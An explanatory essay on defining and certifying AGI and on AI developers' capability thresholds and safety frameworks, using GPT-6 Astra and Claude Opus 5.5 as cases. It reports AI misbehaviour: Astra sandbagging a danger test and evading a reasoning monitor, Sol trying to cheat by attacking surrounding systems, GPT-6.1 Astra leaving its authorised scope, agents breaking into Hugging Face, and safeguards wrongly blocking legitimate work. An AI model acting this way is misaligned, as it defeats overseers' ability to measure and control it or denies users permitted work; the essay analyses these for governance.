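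Definitions of AGI include judgements about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "economically valuable work", which leaves out work nobody pays for. Another proposed test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones. Someone who thinks that caring for a sick parent takes as much intelligence as preparing a tax return has reason to reject all three definitions.

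One reply is that a standard can be useful without being the only correct one. Governments disagree about how much income a household needs, and their poverty lines reflect values. Once a government publishes a line, though, two statisticians with the same data will count the same number of poor households. A published AGI criterion could work the same way, and people who disliked it could still check whether a system had met it.

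Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that common standards allow consistent comparisons, but argue that frameworks that start with this modest aim tend to go beyond it. For example, *Levels of AGI* sets out to provide a common language, but then says that its tests should reflect what people value beyond money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such choices about values a flaw, as long as people make them openly.

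The reply shows that a value-laden test need not be arbitrary, but it doesn't settle who should choose the values. When only companies define AGI, their priorities become everyone's standard without anyone's agreement, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for democratic and participatory alternatives. Aguilera Briones is similarly concerned that countries that import AI may end up with a foreign company's definition in their own laws and no way to challenge or revise it.

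### The OpenAI–Microsoft contract

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft specified who would declare AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that under the original terms, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the authority lay with OpenAI's board, and Microsoft risked losing access to later technology once the board declared AGI or the technology reached a set level of profit. Willison's (2026) history of the clause gives the reported profit figure as $100 billion.

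The great advantage of a profit target is that accountants can check it, but it measures commercial success more than general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needed, or build a general system and lose money on it for years.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced in matching statements (2025) that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which could previously decide alone. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until AGI and a licence until 2032 that would also cover models developed after AGI. TechRadar noted that the announcement described the panel's role in a single sentence. On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement quoted by Willison that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

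Two months later, the companies removed much of the reason for having a panel. Sources disagree about whether it still exists, and the amendment of 27 April is the best guide. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI list the same new terms:

- Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so a declaration of AGI can't end its exclusivity.
- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap.
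- Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause has ended, though he adds "as far as I can tell". Brockman later supported this reading when he told reporters at the Astra launch that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority. The listed terms don't expressly abolish the panel, so some wording about it may survive. But the companies' statements indicate that its verdict would no longer determine who gets the technology or the money.

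The contract had included a procedure for checking a claim of AGI, but the companies made it largely irrelevant about four months before OpenAI's president said he thought the company had achieved AGI. They had good commercial reasons, since fixed dates are easier to plan around than a disputed term. The change also means that a declaration of AGI has fewer consequences. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the market "doesn't care".

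### What a credible certifier would need

A certifier would first have to be independent of everyone who gains from the verdict. In the 2025 contract, OpenAI had reasons to want an early declaration and Microsoft had reasons to want a late one, so judges acceptable to both might have been fair to both. Marcus and Brundage choose their judges the same way. This method works less well for the public, because two companies could agree on a date that suited them and harmed others. A public certifier would need a fee that didn't depend on the result, and members with no stake in AI developers or chipmakers. It should also be barred from selling advice about what its verdicts mean.

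A certifier would also need access to the system. The AGI Society worked from published results, which can change. Live Science reports that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on OpenAI's website. OpenAI also changed the model's published hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. A certifier would have to run the tests itself on a fixed version of the model and keep complete records. It would need the unrestricted version as well as the public one, since OpenAI limits access to some of Astra's abilities.

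Adding experts does not make up for a lack of access. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. If all three rely on the same misleading figures from the developer, they will tend to be wrong together, and the majority may be no more accurate than one expert.

Proper testing would also cost a lot. Marcus and Brundage suggest limiting each task to about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. At that limit, all ten tasks would require about $10 million in computing and two years of one person's work. A developer could easily afford this, but a university group probably couldn't, so the certifier would need a way to make developers pay without letting them choose the tester.

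Before anyone tests the system, the certifier would have to publish a criterion more specific than "human-level". It would have to state the tasks it will draw from, the people it will compare the system with, the permitted tools, the number of attempts and the passing score. The questions themselves can stay private if the rules for choosing them are public. Some judgement will remain, because no formula can determine whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar. Marcus and Brundage give their judges "broad discretion", which is reasonable for a bet between two people who trust the judges. A certifier whose verdict had legal effects would also have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

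Finally, a certifier would need a procedure for changing the criterion, since any test can turn out to be faulty. The mathematics task in the bet, for example, originally required translating arbitrary proofs, until the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the challenge worked. The clarified version uses only proofs that build on results already in formal libraries, or that a system can trace back to them with limited extra reading. Marcus and Brundage published the change and the reason for it well before the deadline. A certifier could do the same and report results under both versions for about a year after each change, so that everyone could see whether a new verdict came from a better system or an easier test.

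The same body should not both choose the definition and measure the system. Choosing a definition means deciding what matters, which is a job for a legislature or the parties to a contract, while measuring a system takes technical skill. A certifier that only measured would report whether a particular version of Astra met a particular version of a published criterion, rather than announce that AGI had arrived. People who preferred a different criterion could ask the certifier to test Astra against that one as well.

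## Thresholds for specific dangers and for safe deployment

On 1 September 2026, two days before Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI could assign this rating without deciding whether Astra was AGI, because the rating depended only on whether the model could do certain dangerous things.

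### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer's safety framework links a threat, a capability threshold, a test and a safeguard. Suppose the threat is that someone with little training makes a known biological weapon. The threshold is the point at which a model would give that person meaningful help. The test might be a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, and the safeguard might be a filter that blocks the answers. If the model does well on the test, the developer needs a working filter before it releases the model.

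OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

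Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, the company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model has reached one, the company reviews the case that the model is safe before launching it externally. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. Anthropic reports its findings for each model in a system card and assesses the overall danger in separate Risk Reports.

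The tests usually measure something related to the threat, such as skill at troubleshooting experiments, because nobody will let a novice build a weapon to see whether a model helps. Experts then judge what the result implies about the threat itself.

### Astra's Critical rating

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw to break in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

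- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, remembered another published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had not been told about.

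The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

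An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Some of the difference may be due to the test conditions, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents in its own trials, whereas Irregular's test environments had no public internet access.

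OpenAI's rating is reasonable, since Astra broke into both a browser and an operating system without guidance. A strict reader could still object that these are not "many" systems, and because the word is vague, OpenAI had to decide how much evidence was enough.

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitors that can stop the model during a task, and trained it to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

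### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and research

Anthropic has one threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with making novel ones (CB-2). The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so Anthropic released it with the same expanded biology safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 falls below the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Those weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can stand in for scarce human experts. This is a sensible way to judge a modest upgrade, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5. The argument also gets weaker each time a new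 model overcomes one of the weaknesses.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research looks more exact. The company asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. For Opus 5.5 it answered no, and said the model is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

Doubling the pace of a whole research programme is harder than it sounds. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

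1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if coding were instant, the speed-up would be only 2, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. AI could therefore greatly change how a company's engineers write code while the company remained below the threshold.

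The company must also work out how much of any speed-up came from AI. If the pace doubled in a year when extra chips alone would have raised it by 40%, AI's contribution is a factor of 2/1.4, or about 1.4. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI, so even a numerical threshold depends on an estimate.

OpenAI tests for a similar danger with separate tasks. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI judged this result below its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

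### Why ruling a capability out is harder than finding it

A single break-in that experts can verify is enough to show that a model can break into a browser, but failed attempts show that it can't only if the assessor has a reason to believe that every other attempt would also fail.

Suppose a model fails at a task in 30 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is given by:

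(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

More trials lower the limit only slowly. It takes about 300 straight failures to reach a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. At 12 hours per attempt, 300 attempts would take 150 days on one machine. The limit is much higher for Irregular's seven hardest challenges. If they were a random sample of similar problems, seven failures would be compatible with a model that could solve about a third of such problems.

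These limits also apply only to the prompts, tools and time that the assessor allowed. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software might bring out abilities that its tests missed. For example, Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, and repeating the test in the first harness, however many times, would not have revealed that gain.

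The model might also deliberately underperform on a danger test. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. A low score on a danger test is therefore less reassuring for Astra than for Sol, although the experiment doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

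### Treating a model as dangerous when in doubt

A company that can't rule out a capability can act as if the model has it, as OpenAI did with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many Astra-related projects then stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, it had strengthened many of its controls.

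It also treats Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution. The rating draws on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Astra refuses many of these questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
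| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeds the threshold on two tests by its plain score and on three by its adjusted score. The third result depends on 16 of 60 questions that Astra declined to answer fully, all of which the adjusted score counts as correct. This surely overstates what Astra knows, but it prevents a company from making a model look harmless by training it to refuse. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change the rating.

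Safeguards can also block legitimate work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Software defenders often need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

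Even knowing more about the user doesn't always settle whether a request is dangerous. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude in May for a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Such research can help with vaccines, but Anthropic found signs of a link to a military research body. The company said it could not always tell weapons work from medicine, and it chose to block the activity.

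As with declaring AGI, acting on a low probability of danger makes sense if missing a real danger would do far more harm than a needless restriction. But a precautionary High rating is a different finding from a demonstrated one, even though both call for the same safeguards. If a company gives every new model the same precautionary rating, outsiders can't tell from the ratings when the danger became real.

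### What happened when novices tried it

OpenAI suspects that the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is practical laboratory skill, which a written test can't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) measured this skill in a randomised trial of 153 novices, who worked either with AI models available in mid-2025 or with the internet alone. They attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus.

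The primary result was null. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. Models were already scoring well on written biology questions, so the result is also a reason for caution about written tests.

But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the completion rate. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

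The results for individual tasks weakly suggest some benefit from AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without it. None of the differences was statistically significant, though, and the trial's combined estimate for a typical task ranged from a moderately lower success rate with AI to well over double the rate without it.

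The trial also provides little evidence about the decisions companies made in late 2026. The models it tested were more than a year old by then, and the participants were beginners, so the result doesn't show whether a model could help an expert make something new. CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level for biology both concern novel threats. For the Critical level, OpenAI relies on four tests of prediction, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four, but OpenAI describes the pass marks as preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

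### When a capable model isn't ready

OpenAI released Astra although it had reached the highest level for cyber capability, but then held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the successor did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites it as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The reported problem concerned the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, so no score for hacking or biology would have revealed it.

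A model below the top threshold can also do harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI says its ordinary production safeguards would have prevented the attack, so the same model could have been acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another.

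Tests of behaviour have the same problem as tests for dangerous abilities, because both have to rule something out. After the break-in, OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Despite this large improvement, OpenAI later added a note to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved within a month of Astra's launch, which suggests that good results for one model can't safely be assumed to hold for the next version.

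One way to combine this evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. It makes numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if misalignment had gone unnoticed. A critic who doubts that Anthropic could detect covert capabilities, for instance, can see which claim to challenge and which later claims depend on it.

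The argument must cover how the safeguards work together. Suppose a harmful action must get past the model's own training, a monitor that reads its reasoning, and a monitor that watches its actions, and each misses one case in ten. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail once in 1,000 cases. If anything that fools one monitor also fools the other, all three fail once in 100. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely. But Astra's greater control over its written reasoning could weaken every safeguard that relies on reading that reasoning.

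Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. In its guidelines of 29 September, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only one stage of training, not deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release.

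### Triggers in law

Some laws also impose duties on AI developers without defining AGI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption.

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Regulators can check such a number before anyone agrees on a test, and a developer knows in advance that its model will qualify. But computation is a crude guide to danger. A specialised biology model could be dangerous well below the threshold, and a model can gain abilities from better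 tools without more training.

Other laws rely more on developers' own procedures. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. Illinois will go further by requiring independent audits from 2028. The effect of these audits will depend on what auditors examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, the company will still choose the thresholds.

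### Companies that judge themselves

Developers currently write the thresholds, choose the tests and decide whether a model has passed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, consists of the company's own leaders. Outside testers such as Irregular and SecureBio provide evidence but don't make the decision.

Critics say this leaves too much room for discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework doesn't make clear how much assurance a safeguard must provide. It also calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and points out that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model in February 2026 but thought the decision process was "breaking down" and would not reliably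 get the right answer for later models.

The companies have also changed their rules as their models approached the limits. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. A month later, the company judged that Opus 5.5 had crossed neither. Revising a threshold can be reasonable, since people understand a danger better as it gets closer. But unless a company reports results under both the old and new versions, as a good certifier would, outsiders can't tell how much of a favourable verdict comes from the revision.

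Companies' self-assessments have sometimes gone against their own commercial interests. OpenAI's Critical rating delayed a major product, and the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that the frameworks can restrain a company that chooses to follow them, but not whether it would still follow them if a rival were about to release a similar model.

### Are specific dangers enough?

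A threshold for a specific danger is much easier to test than one for AGI. Two people who disagree about whether Astra is generally intelligent can still agree that it broke into the browser, because they can check whether the attack runs. The threshold also has a purpose, which helps settle borderline cases. If assessors disagree about whether a system is "hardened", they can ask whether attacks on systems like it would cause severe harm.

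The drawback is that a list of dangers covers only what its authors thought to include. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for AI persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in the 2025 revision. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI has since addressed harmful manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers loss of control.

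Some risks come from the range of a system's abilities and may not belong to any one category. An agent could be below every threshold and still be fairly good at finding software flaws, impersonating a colleague and following a plan for weeks. Someone who wanted to rob a bank might need all three, and separate tests of each would not show how well the agent combines them. A system could also cause great disruption by doing ordinary office work cheaply, even if it had no ability that counts as dangerous under a safety framework.

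Broad ability tests can help here, even if no score on them marks the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's August evaluations found large advances in Astra's general coding alongside its advances in cybersecurity. A sudden rise in a general ability is therefore a good reason to rerun tests for every danger that depends on it, and to write new ones for the combinations it makes possible.
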